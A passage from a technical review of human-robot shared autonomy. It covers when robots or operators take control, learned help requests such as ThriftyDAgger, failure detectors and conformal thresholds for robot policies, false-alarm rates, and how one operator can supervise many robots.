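The switch counts fit this account. Mixed-initiative runs had six more switches than human-initiative runs, and the software started 3.4 switches per run. If operators had reversed all of these, the total would have risen by nearly seven. Participants said they generally trusted the software but sometimes found it intrusive and felt unable to drive freely. Others thought it redundant because they could easily press the button themselves.

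Runs with more software switches also took longer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because slower drivers may have needed more help and a longer run gives the software more time to switch.

Both of the design's assumptions had failed. The operator was unwilling to give up control, and the autonomous navigation could not do better at a task it had no information about. Simmons and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their assembly robots. As remedies, Chiou and colleagues propose software that predicts where the operator is heading, detects whether the operator is tired or busy, explains each switch, and negotiates with the operator before control changes hands. The operator could then refuse a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software could insist on one in an emergency.

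Chiou and Stolkin later tested the first two remedies with other colleagues. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added a webcam that tracked the operator's head to tell whether they were attending to the screen. They also added a program that estimated which of several possible destinations the operator was driving towards. The new software applies its rules in order of importance and acts on the first that fits:

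1. It never hands the robot to someone who is looking away.
2. It takes over if the operator looks away while the robot is moving under joypad control.
3. It leaves the operator alone while they appear to be exploring.
4. Otherwise it falls back on the speed error.

Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site, using the old switcher in some runs and the new one in others. The experimenters counted an average of 9.9 conflicts per run with the old switcher and 4.8 with the new one, and participants reported a similar drop. The average number of collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23. (The paper gives a p value of 0.23 for collisions, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.023, so the printed p value is probably a misprint.) Neither completion time nor workload changed significantly.

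The test favoured the new software because the task had people explore marked areas, the situation the old switcher handled worst. Even so, operators faced roughly one conflict a minute in runs that lasted about four and a half minutes.

### When people decide to step in

The switcher's timing was copied from people, so it matters how good people's timing is. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

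The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered. They set the reference time for intervening at the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 s at a failure point they had designed.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to plain signs such as a stationary robot or a nearby wall, while experienced operators gave the robot longer to free itself. Robots covered more area after the other two groups intervened than when left alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference. Their early timing may not explain this, since novices also placed worse waypoints. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage that was causing the problem.

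In another tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Only a few people noticed. Most of the others had already used their single intervention when the robot didn't need help.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8, and intermediates at only 4.2. These ratings come from 19 people; the other eight did not complete the question. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help explicitly.

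Five experienced operators are too few to establish how experts behave in general. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Someone who can intervene only once may also choose a different moment than a supervisor who can step in again a minute later.

Needless intervention also occurs in experiments with robot arms. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They tended to take over when progress stalled, a sensible cue similar to the one Chiou and colleagues programmed. But when the researchers scored individual actions against a reference for each task, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. A takeover can succeed overall despite some poor movements, so these figures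 don't measure how many takeovers were mistakes. They do undermine any design that assumes the human's action is always correct.

The best moment to intervene also depends on what the intervention is for. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) retrained copies of one policy on expert corrections that began at different points in a simulated drawer-opening task, using the same amount of expert data for each copy. Copies trained on corrections from the start succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% for those trained on corrections from step 80. The experiment didn't test whether people can judge when waiting is worthwhile, because no human supervisor chose those moments.

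Supervisors can also wait too long to step in because they trust the machine too much. The best recent experimental evidence comes from a study of software agents rather than robots, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). People checking the agents' work caught hidden defects more often straight after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if a correct result came between the failure and the defect. Robot supervisors may well behave similarly, in which case a robot that rarely fails would get the least attentive supervision.

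Interviews with drivers show both tendencies. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes 103 interviews in which Nordhoff and others found over-trust among users of Tesla's driver-assistance software. It also describes interviews by Chu and others with 26 professional safety drivers, who took over early because they had learned to expect defects in the software. An early takeover by someone who knows the machine's faults differs from one by a novice who sees a wall, though both would look the same in a log.

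### Alerts that take account of the helper

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) from the CSIRO group next trained software to send an alert when the robot was unlikely to make progress by itself and human intervention was likely to help. This resembles the expected-time rule of the assembly robots. The software learned from 134 simulated missions, in which simulated operators imitated the novices and experts of the earlier study. Training rewarded alerts that led to useful help and penalised unnecessary ones.

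Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, as it explored an outdoor site. They also had to keep checking the robot's identifications of objects, a task that competed for their attention. Each person did three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the learned alerts and one with alerts from fixed rules. The fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 s or had covered no new ground for 10 s. Participants decided whether to respond to each alert.

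With the learned alerts, the robot explored 678 m² on average, significantly more than both the 596 m² under the fixed rules and the 569 m² without alerts. The learned software also sent fewer alerts than the fixed rules, 10.7 per session compared with 17.0, and participants reported the lowest workload with it. Its alerts led to an intervention and then to measurable progress 63% of the time, compared with 47% under the fixed rules. Recovery after an alert was not significantly faster.

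People did better with the learned alerts, but they did not trust the robot significantly more or rate those alerts as more useful. The researchers suggest that the fixed rules were easier to understand because they responded to things a person could see, such as the robot stopping. Several participants said that alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects and would otherwise have missed the problem.

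## A robot arm that asks when its situation looks unfamiliar or risky

A robot exploring a tunnel is visibly in trouble when it stops covering new ground, but a robot arm threading a ring over a peg may show nothing until the ring jams, so its software has to look for other signs. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) proposed that the robot request a takeover if its situation is unlike those in its training data, or if it will probably fail at the task. Their software also retrained the robot's policy on the human's corrections, a method called DAgger.

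ThriftyDAgger is system-initiative, so nobody has to watch the robots constantly. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, defined the burden on the operator as:

B = C × (L + I)

- C is the number of takeovers in one attempt at the task.
- I is the number of actions the human performs in each takeover.
- L is the time lost in switching to the human and back, counted in actions.

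If switching control takes as long as 30 actions per takeover, ten takeovers of two actions each take as long as 320 actions, while one takeover of 20 actions takes as long as 50. A robot should therefore ask rarely and keep the operator until the trouble is over.

### Novelty and risk

To measure novelty, the researchers trained five copies of the policy, each on a different random sample of the human's demonstrations. The copies propose similar actions in situations where demonstrations are plentiful, but may disagree elsewhere. An action is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. The novelty of a situation is the variance of each number across the five copies, averaged over the list. For example, if the copies propose moving 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 cm to the right, the variance of that number is 0.004. If they propose 1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 2.0 and −1.5 cm,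 the variance is 2.3, and there is no good reason for the robot to follow any of the proposals.

Novelty misses some of the hardest moments. Every successful demonstration includes lowering the ring onto the peg, so the copies may well agree there, yet a small error jams the ring. The second signal is meant for such bottlenecks. It uses a separate network, Q, which estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy:

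Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The network is trained to output 1 in a goal state and, in any other state, 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next state. Each success thus gradually raises the estimates for the states that led to it, while estimates for states that don't lead to success stay low. The factor of 0.9999 hardly matters, since a certain success 175 steps away, the longest attempt the researchers allowed in the ring task, still scores 0.98. The estimates don't have to be accurate probabilities as long as they separate risky states from the rest.

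In two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot requested help when it predicted that its action would differ from the human's. Hoque and colleagues considered this a poor measure of danger because a gripper can take many safe paths across open space but few when closing on an object.

### Turning a budget into thresholds

The operator sets a budget, the share of time steps in which the robot may request help. The researchers set it at 1%. The software sets the novelty threshold at the 99th percentile of novelty across all states the robot has visited so far. It sets the risk threshold the same way and recalculates both after each attempt. The robot requests a takeover when either value exceeds its threshold.

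This is much easier than choosing a risk threshold by hand, but each signal gets its own 1% budget, so the total can exceed 1%. In the ring task, novelty triggered switches at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, so together they could have used nearly twice the budget. The thresholds are also relative to each robot's usual states. A robot that fails half the time and one that fails once in a thousand attempts will both request help in the worst 1% of those states, although the second hardly needs any.

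The budget limits how often takeovers start, but not how long they last. In training on the ring task, the human performed 4,153 of the 10,000 actions, or about 42%, under a budget of 1%. The researchers accept long takeovers because they assume that the burden comes mainly from switching, so a different budget would suit anyone who pays operators by the minute.

The takeovers were long because the rule for returning control was stricter than the rule for requesting help. Risk has to reach the 99th percentile for states the robot has visited to start a takeover, but it has to fall below the median to end one. The policy's action also has to be close to the human's before the takeover can end, so the software keeps calculating what the policy would do while the human controls the arm.

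With a single threshold, control would switch rapidly between the robot and the operator. If the robot requested help at a risk of 0.70 and resumed just below that, the operator might lower the risk to 0.69, lose control, and get another request a moment later. Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. While the operator is in control, the robot's action can also be compared with the operator's, which is a better test of familiarity than the five copies provide.

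### Rings, blocks and a cable

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Each policy started from 30 human demonstrations, and an operator at a keyboard then helped during 10,000 steps of further training. The researchers tested the finished policies with and without the operator's help. They compared ThriftyDAgger with the two earlier methods. They also compared it with HG-DAgger, in which the operator watches and decides when to step in, and with plain imitation learning on extra demonstrations.

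| Method | What starts a takeover | Successes alone | Successes with help | Takeovers per success | Human actions per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Nothing | 24 of 100 | Not tested | None | None |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement with the human | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.00 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | The same, with a stricter rule for returning control | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.73 | 12.6 |
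| HG-DAgger | The operator | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 | 17.1 |
| Novelty only | Novelty | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 | 9.8 |
| Risk only | Risk | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 | 21.3 |

With ThriftyDAgger, a policy that failed 27% of the time on its own had no failures in 20 attempts with human help. This is a good result, but 20 attempts are too few to rule out a true failure rate of 10%.

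The two versions with one signal each can be compared directly because both policies succeeded 49% of the time without help. With help, success rose to 90% with the novelty signal and 60% with the risk signal. Novelty was the more useful signal for getting help in this task, perhaps partly because it led to 30 takeovers in the 20 attempts, compared with 12 for risk.

Hoque and colleagues also conclude, from how often the robot succeeded without help, that their software chose moments for intervention at least as informative as those an expert would choose. The evidence for this is weaker, because ThriftyDAgger's policy, which did better, learned from 4,153 human actions during training, more than twice the 1,705 that HG-DAgger's policy learned from.

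In a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, HG-DAgger's policy this time did slightly better than ThriftyDAgger's, succeeding alone in 56 of 100 attempts compared with 52. The novelty-only version succeeded in 31 and the risk-only version in 8.

In the physical experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot had to lay a red cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The policy saw only small camera images. After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and the imitation-only policy in none. With human help, the ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger policies each succeeded in all 15 attempts, with six takeovers each. Those takeovers required 23 human actions for ThriftyDAgger and 41 for HG-DAgger. The software therefore did about as well as a person who watched the whole time, at least in a workspace 10 cm across where a safeguard kept the gripper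 off the pegs.

### Three robots and a card game

Ten people then each supervised three simulated arms working on the ring task. Under the three system-initiative methods, participants played a memory game with cards until a chime announced a request. Requests went into a queue, and participants returned to the game once they had cleared the queue. Under HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots. Everyone tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each.

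| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings placed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Pairs of cards found | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Time spent teleoperating | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Length of session | 793 s | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s |

Robots using ThriftyDAgger placed 80% more rings than robots using the next best methods, and participants found 58% more pairs of cards. Participants reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Some complained that robots using SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar situations.

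The comparison doesn't isolate the value of novelty and risk, because the robot asked for help at different rates under each method. SafeDAgger used its inventors' recommended threshold, which marked about 20% of states as unsafe. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) suggests that this difference in rates could matter. In its tests on activity recognition, several measures of uncertainty led to similar decisions about when to defer, while the choice of threshold had a much larger effect. This held only when the underlying model was reasonably competent; a weaker model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors.

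Even under ThriftyDAgger, participants who each oversaw three robots spent 58% of the session teleoperating. These policies were far from letting one operator look after ten robots.

### Failure detectors for newer policies

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Running five copies of a VLA takes a lot of computation, and the model may receive an instruction that nobody tested. Most work since 2025 has therefore added a small failure detector to a single policy. The detector produces a score throughout the attempt. A high score triggers an alarm, and the robot can then stop or ask for help.

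In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built detectors that learn only from successful attempts, since failures are too varied to collect in full. Their best detector learns what the robot usually observes during successful attempts, so it in effect detects novelty. They tested it in simulation and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures slightly overstate performance because they use the best detector in each setting.

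A vision-language-action model (VLA) is supposed to handle unfamiliar tasks, so novelty is an awkward signal that it needs help. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) instead uses the VLA's internal activations from just before it produces an action. The researchers found that these activations look similar when the VLA is failing, even in different tasks. They trained a small network on successes and failures from some tasks and tested it on others. Given one failed and one successful attempt at an unseen simulated task, the detector scored the failure higher about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The VLA's confidence in its actions was much less useful, at 54–62%.

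That confidence may still help if software tracks it over time. *INSIGHT* (2025) reports that a network that followed how a VLA's uncertainty changed from moment to moment predicted the need for help far better than a single score for the whole sequence did.

A useful alarm also has to come early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 8 of 11 failures on a real robot working at a stove, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The median alarm came two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt. That is enough time for a robot to halt but, judging by Sellner's replay experiment, not for a person to switch from other work and understand the scene.

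Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, to learn what leads up to it. They scored detectors on the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. On unseen real-robot tasks, their detector scored 26% and the best earlier one scored 25%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20%, so early warning on unfamiliar real tasks is still only slightly better than chance.

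### What conformal calibration guarantees

All these detectors need a threshold, and researchers often set it by conformal calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a simple version. Engineers collect successful attempts that the detector was not trained on and record the highest score in each. With n attempts and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the standard threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

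With 99 successful attempts and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th value, counting up from the lowest. If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This is true whatever the score measures and however it is distributed.

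Like Xu and colleagues, *SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold varies during the attempt, because scores naturally rise and fall as the task proceeds. This version's guarantee has the same form.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds even for an uninformative score or a detector that never raises an alarm. It also applies to each attempt as a whole, so at α = 5%, a robot could produce ten false alarms in a day of 200 successful attempts.

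Engineers can limit misses by calibrating on failures as well. Podolinsky and colleagues looked for thresholds that would meet both a false-alarm target and an early-detection target with 90% confidence. On familiar tasks, every threshold the method found met both targets. In 4 to 7 of 14 test runs it found none because the detector couldn't achieve the requested rates, which is useful to know before deployment.

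Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new attempt and the calibration attempts are so alike that shuffling their order would make no difference. Robots can easily violate this assumption. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, and changes in the environment or in operators' behavior as causes. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel in advance or swapped in a green one, some detectors flagged nearly every attempt, including the successful ones. Recalibrating in the new setting helped, but it first required successful attempts in that setting.

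In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), conformal bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held less often than that in nearly all cases. Podolinsky and colleagues found that a common conformal method met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks. Their own joint method met the target in 40–86% of the runs where it produced a threshold.

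Changing the policy can also void the guarantee, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out for teams of controllers that adjust to one another. A robot that retrains on its operator's corrections has the same problem. Retraining changes where the robot goes and what scores it produces, so a threshold calibrated on the old policy no longer carries its guarantee.

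### Why most requests can be needless

Even if the calibration holds, most alarms may be false. Suppose a detector examines a robot's work in windows of ten seconds, and failures occur in 1 of 500 windows. The detector catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other windows. In 100,000 windows there are 200 failures, and the result is:

| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
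| Failure | 200 | 190 |
| No failure | 99,800 | 1,996 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,186 |

Only 190 of the 2,186 requests are needed, about 9%. The general formula, which Podolinsky and colleagues recommend to anyone deploying a detector, is Bayes' rule:

P(failure given an alarm) = (π × d) / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

Here π is the share of windows with a failure, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.19% before half the requests were needed. Raising d from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of requests that are needed.

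The 100,000 windows make up about 278 hours of work, so the operator gets roughly eight requests an hour. If the policy improves until failures are ten times rarer, the detector raises 19 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones. The operator's workload falls by less than 8%, and fewer than 1 in 100 requests are needed. A better policy therefore saves little operator time unless the false-alarm rate falls too. People who answer a hundred needless requests for each real one may also stop looking carefully.

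Podolinsky and colleagues report much higher figures, guaranteeing that at least 58–71% of alarms are real. They could guarantee this with false-alarm targets of 10–50% only because failures were common in their test data. The guarantee would be far lower for a robot that rarely fails.

Requiring two signals to agree can reduce false alarms. ThriftyDAgger requests help if either novelty or risk is high, and the detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also raises an alarm if either of its two scores is too high. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead requires both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. This rule let many more successful attempts continue without an alarm than an "either" rule did, and it still predicted 91% of failures. The paper suggests considering the "either" rule where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

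### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for simulated arms that stop and start again. In one condition, 13.7% of attempts failed, all by running out of time at step 220. The paper weights time so that a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset. Stopping an attempt at the start when it would have failed saves 220 steps, equivalent to about 0.23 of a reset. Stopping one that would have succeeded wastes a reset and requires another attempt, a loss about five times as large as that saving.

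With those weights, even a detector that flagged every failure immediately would only break even with never intervening if it raised false alarms in 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts, across the two main conditions. A detector that waited for the arm to stop making progress caught 88% of failures in the condition above, but on average only at step 133. It needed a false-alarm rate of 1% to break even, and its actual rate was 7%. A detector modelled on *SAFE*, with its threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, had a rate of 26.5% on held-out tasks. In the main conditions, there was no clear evidence that any detector was better than never intervening.

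These numbers depend on failures doing little harm. Running out of time in a simulator breaks nothing, but a real robot might drop a glass or hit a person, and avoiding that would justify many more false alarms. Dismissing a request after a glance at a video also takes a human less effort than a reset.

The experiment nevertheless shows that a correct alarm may come too late. The researchers restored the simulator to saved moments in 66 failed attempts and had the robot try again from each. Only 14 of the attempts had any saved moment from which the policy alone had a convincing chance of success, of at least 50%. Adding a simple scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released the object and backed away, raised this to 34. A skilled teleoperator might save more, but the researchers didn't test one.

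*Body and Soul* (2026) also identifies recovery as the bottleneck. It cites a study in which Soddy and others predicted failures early but found that none of four automatic interventions reliably improved success. This leaves a role for a human operator, provided the robot stops early enough for the operator to intervene.

### Confident failures

Some failures trigger no alarm. Suppose every demonstration of the ring task showed a single ring on the table, but now there are two. All five copies of the policy may agree on the wrong ring because they share the same gap in their training data. The risk network may also rate the attempt as safe, because it has learned that grasping a ring usually leads to success. Unless the goal check distinguishes the rings, the software will record the attempt as a success and learn from it.

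Errors of this sort are common in VLAs. In the failures examined in *Body and Soul*, the robot chose the wrong target in an estimated 24% and lost track of the order of steps or its progress in another 19%. Those figures don't show how certain the policy was, but a robot can choose the wrong object without moving hesitantly or unusually. Gaus and colleagues found that uncertainty measures were close to chance at detecting fine differences in meaning, even when they ranked ordinary errors well.

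Robots can also fail to notice that an action didn't work. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes an arm that misses a bowl and then carries its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding something. Detectors can catch some of these cases. The detector in *SAFE* raised an alarm when a robot missed its grasp but went on to the placing movement.

Another approach is to check the result separately from the policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which uses one method to detect erratic actions. To detect steady but useless ones, it uses a model trained on images and text to examine the robot's progress. Its developers say that these two categories may not cover every failure and that they can't guarantee Sentinel will catch any.

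Calibration can't guarantee a warning system's miss rate for a type of failure nobody has recorded. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system's miss rate stayed near the 5% target when known types of failure became more or less frequent. When the calibration data left out one type, misses rose as that type became more common.

As in Sellner's system-initiative runs, the operators in the ThriftyDAgger user study couldn't have caught such failures themselves, because the teleoperation screen stayed black until a robot asked for help.

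## Choosing which of twelve robots an operator should help

A queue of requests, like the one in the ThriftyDAgger user study, is good enough when requests rarely overlap. With twelve robots, several may need help at once, and the first to request it isn't necessarily the one that needs it most. Swamy and colleagues use software that chooses a robot by imitating the operator. The software records which robots a person chooses to control in a fleet of four, which is small enough for one person to watch. It then predicts which robot that person would choose from a fleet of twelve if they could watch them all.

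The method has four phases:

1. The operator controls a single robot, and the software trains a policy on the recorded actions.
2. The operator looks after four robots running on this policy and can switch between them freely. The software learns from these choices.
3. The operator looks after twelve robots, and the software decides which one they control.
4. The software retrains the policy on the operator's actions from phase 3.

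The researchers deliberately used a crude policy to represent tasks that even the best policies do imperfectly. In each state, it repeated the operator's action from the most similar recorded state. They tested the method in a version of the video game *Doom*, where each robot had to cross three linked rooms to reach a goal, avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. A robot's state consisted of four numbers: two for its position, one for the direction it faced and one for its health.

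### Turning scores into choices

The software assumes that the operator has a private score for how useful it would be to take over each robot. The chance of choosing robot i from a fleet of n is then:

P(i) = exp(φ(s_i)) / [exp(φ(s_1)) + … + exp(φ(s_n))]

Here s_i is the state of robot i, and the function φ turns a state into a score. This is the Luce choice model, which assumes that people usually choose the robot with the highest score but sometimes choose another, especially when the scores are close.

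Suppose four robots have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(2) is about 7.39, the operator has a 7.39 / 10.39 = 71% chance of choosing the robot that scored 2 and about a 10% chance of choosing each of the others. If the fleet grows to twelve and the extra robots also score 0, the 71% chance falls to 40%. In phase 3 the software doesn't use these probabilities and always picks the robot with the highest score.

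Nobody can observe the scores directly, so a small neural network estimates them from the choices in phase 2. Training penalises the network by −log P for each choice, where P is the probability the network assigned to the robot the operator chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.34 if the operator chose the last robot and 2.34 if they chose one of the others.

Adding 5 to every robot's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore rank the robots without indicating whether any robot needs help. The software always assigns the operator to one of them. A company that wanted its operators to do other work between requests would still need a detector with a threshold.

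### Why comparisons work better than labels

An operator can control only one robot at a time. If one robot is about to enter a hazard while another is stuck in a corner, the operator will probably save the first. A simpler approach, training a classifier to tell recorded states labeled "intervened" from those labeled "not", would then treat the stuck robot's state as one that needed no help.

Some invented scores show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a robot near a hazard scores 4, a stuck robot scores 2 and a robot in no trouble scores 0. In a fleet of four with one robot near a hazard, one stuck and two in no trouble, the operator chooses the stuck one about 12% of the time. When all four are in no trouble, the operator still controls one of them, so each has a 25% chance of being chosen. If robots mostly get stuck while another is near a hazard, and the whole fleet is usually in no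 trouble, the classifier will learn to rank a robot in no trouble above a stuck one.

The Luce model avoids this by comparing each robot only with the others present at the same time. In the mixed fleet, the operator chooses the stuck robot about seven times as often as either robot that is not in trouble, so the model correctly learns that the operator favors stuck robots.

Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches using a simulated operator, so that they would know the true scores. They defined a robot's true score as its expected reward with the operator in control minus its expected reward under its own policy. A robot that the operator cannot help therefore scores low, even if its situation is bad. The Luce model's first choice was the robot with the highest true score 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier. Choosing one of the twelve robots at random would be right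 about 8% of the time.

The fleet also earned more reward with the Luce model than with the classifier, and only slightly less than with the true scores. The test suited the method because the simulated operator had a fixed score for each state, which a person might not have.

### Twelve people and three small robots

Twelve people then tested the whole procedure in a user study. Each managed twelve robots under two conditions, in varied order. In one, they could see every robot and chose which one to help. In the other, the software switched them to the robot it had chosen every 15 time steps. An earlier version had only highlighted the suggested robot, but pilot users found that confusing and preferred the automatic switch.

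Fleets earned significantly more reward when the software chose which robot the operator should help (p < 0.001). The learned scores also differed between people. One person's model gave higher scores to robots near the goal, where the policy trained on that person's actions tended to fail, and another's gave higher scores to robots near health packs for the same reason.

The study didn't test software that switched people between robots at random or in a fixed rotation. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people no longer having to search twelve screens, regardless of which robot the software chose. The simulation suggests that good choices also matter, but it can't show how much they helped these participants.

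Participants rated how far they agreed with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral:

| Average rating | Own choice | Software's choice |
|---|---|---|
| It was easy to guide the robots | 2.92 | 4.50 |
| I was successful | 2.25 | 3.92 |
| It was easy, after seeing the score | 2.67 | 4.17 |
| I was successful, after seeing the score | 2.92 | 3.25 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Even with assistance, people on average disagreed that they had been successful. The study therefore shows that the software made a hard job easier, but not whether one person can manage twelve such robots well.

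Retraining the policy on the actions from phase 3 showed no significant gain from assisted choice (p = 0.59), although it had in the simulation. Swamy and colleagues suggest that switching every 15 steps was too infrequent to collect enough informative demonstrations.

The researchers also tried the method on NVIDIA JetBots, small wheeled robots that drove laps around buckets. The software learned from 1,300 choices between two robots and then chose among three, switching every five seconds. Over five one-minute trials, the team completed more laps with assistance. However, the operator was one of the researchers and knew what the method was supposed to achieve, and the software chose among only one more robot than it had trained on. The demonstration shows that the software runs on real robots, but it adds little evidence that the method helps an ordinary operator.

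The method is limited by the quality of the choices it copies. For example, a model trained on the CSIRO novices would copy their habit of stepping in early. Swamy and colleagues also note that people may change their strategy as the fleet grows, so choices among four robots may be a poor guide to choices among twelve.

### When one robot's need depends on another's

The Luce model computes each robot's score from that robot's state alone, so the network can score twelve robots as easily as four. The researchers write that the model could not practically handle a large fleet if scores depended on how robots affected one another. Ignoring such effects caused no trouble in their simulation because every robot had its own environment.

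Delivery robots share pavements, so one stopped robot can block others. Suppose one stops in a narrow gateway with five waiting behind it, and each of the six scores 1, while a seventh, alone in another street, scores 2. The software sends the operator to the seventh, although moving the robot in the gateway would free all six. The assumption that each robot can be scored separately fails even more plainly for Sellner's assembly team, where the arm couldn't insert a beam unless the crane was holding the node.

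It also matters which robot the operator is already helping, because switching to another means understanding a new scene. The formula has no term for this effort, and the fixed switching interval in the user study only limits how often the operator has to make it.

Robots can also get into trouble at the same time without affecting one another. For example, a downpour might push half a fleet into out-of-distribution states. Even a perfect ranking couldn't make up for having too few operators, because each operator can help only one robot at a time.

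### How many robots one person can serve

The number of robots that one person can operate at once is called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it in 2003 as one of several measures of how much attention a robot demands. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then described how to measure it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as:

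Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

- NT is neglect time, how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum.
- IT is interaction time, how long the operator spends with the robot each time.

If a delivery robot can run unattended for 110 s (its neglect time) and each interaction takes 10 s, it needs the operator for 10 s in every 120 s, so one operator can handle 12 robots, a fan-out of 12. Doubling the neglect time to 220 s raises the fan-out to 23. Halving the interaction time to 5 s does the same, so a better screen can raise the fan-out as much as a policy that runs twice as long unattended.

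A fan-out of 12 assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one. Suppose instead that the time a robot works alone and the time the operator takes to help it both vary randomly, following exponential distributions. With twelve robots, the operator is then busy 84% of the time, and a robot waits an average of about 23 s for help that takes an average of 10 s. With eight robots, the average wait falls to about 10 s.

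Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to the model and compared its predictions using a simulation of unmanned aircraft. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list three kinds of wait: the time to understand and solve a problem, the time a vehicle queues while the operator deals with others, and the delay caused by the operator's lack of situational awareness. Including these waits reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%, which would lower a fan-out of 12 to 4. Lost situational awareness was the main cause, and it alone cut capacity by 36% even in a highly automated system designed to need the operator only for exceptions.

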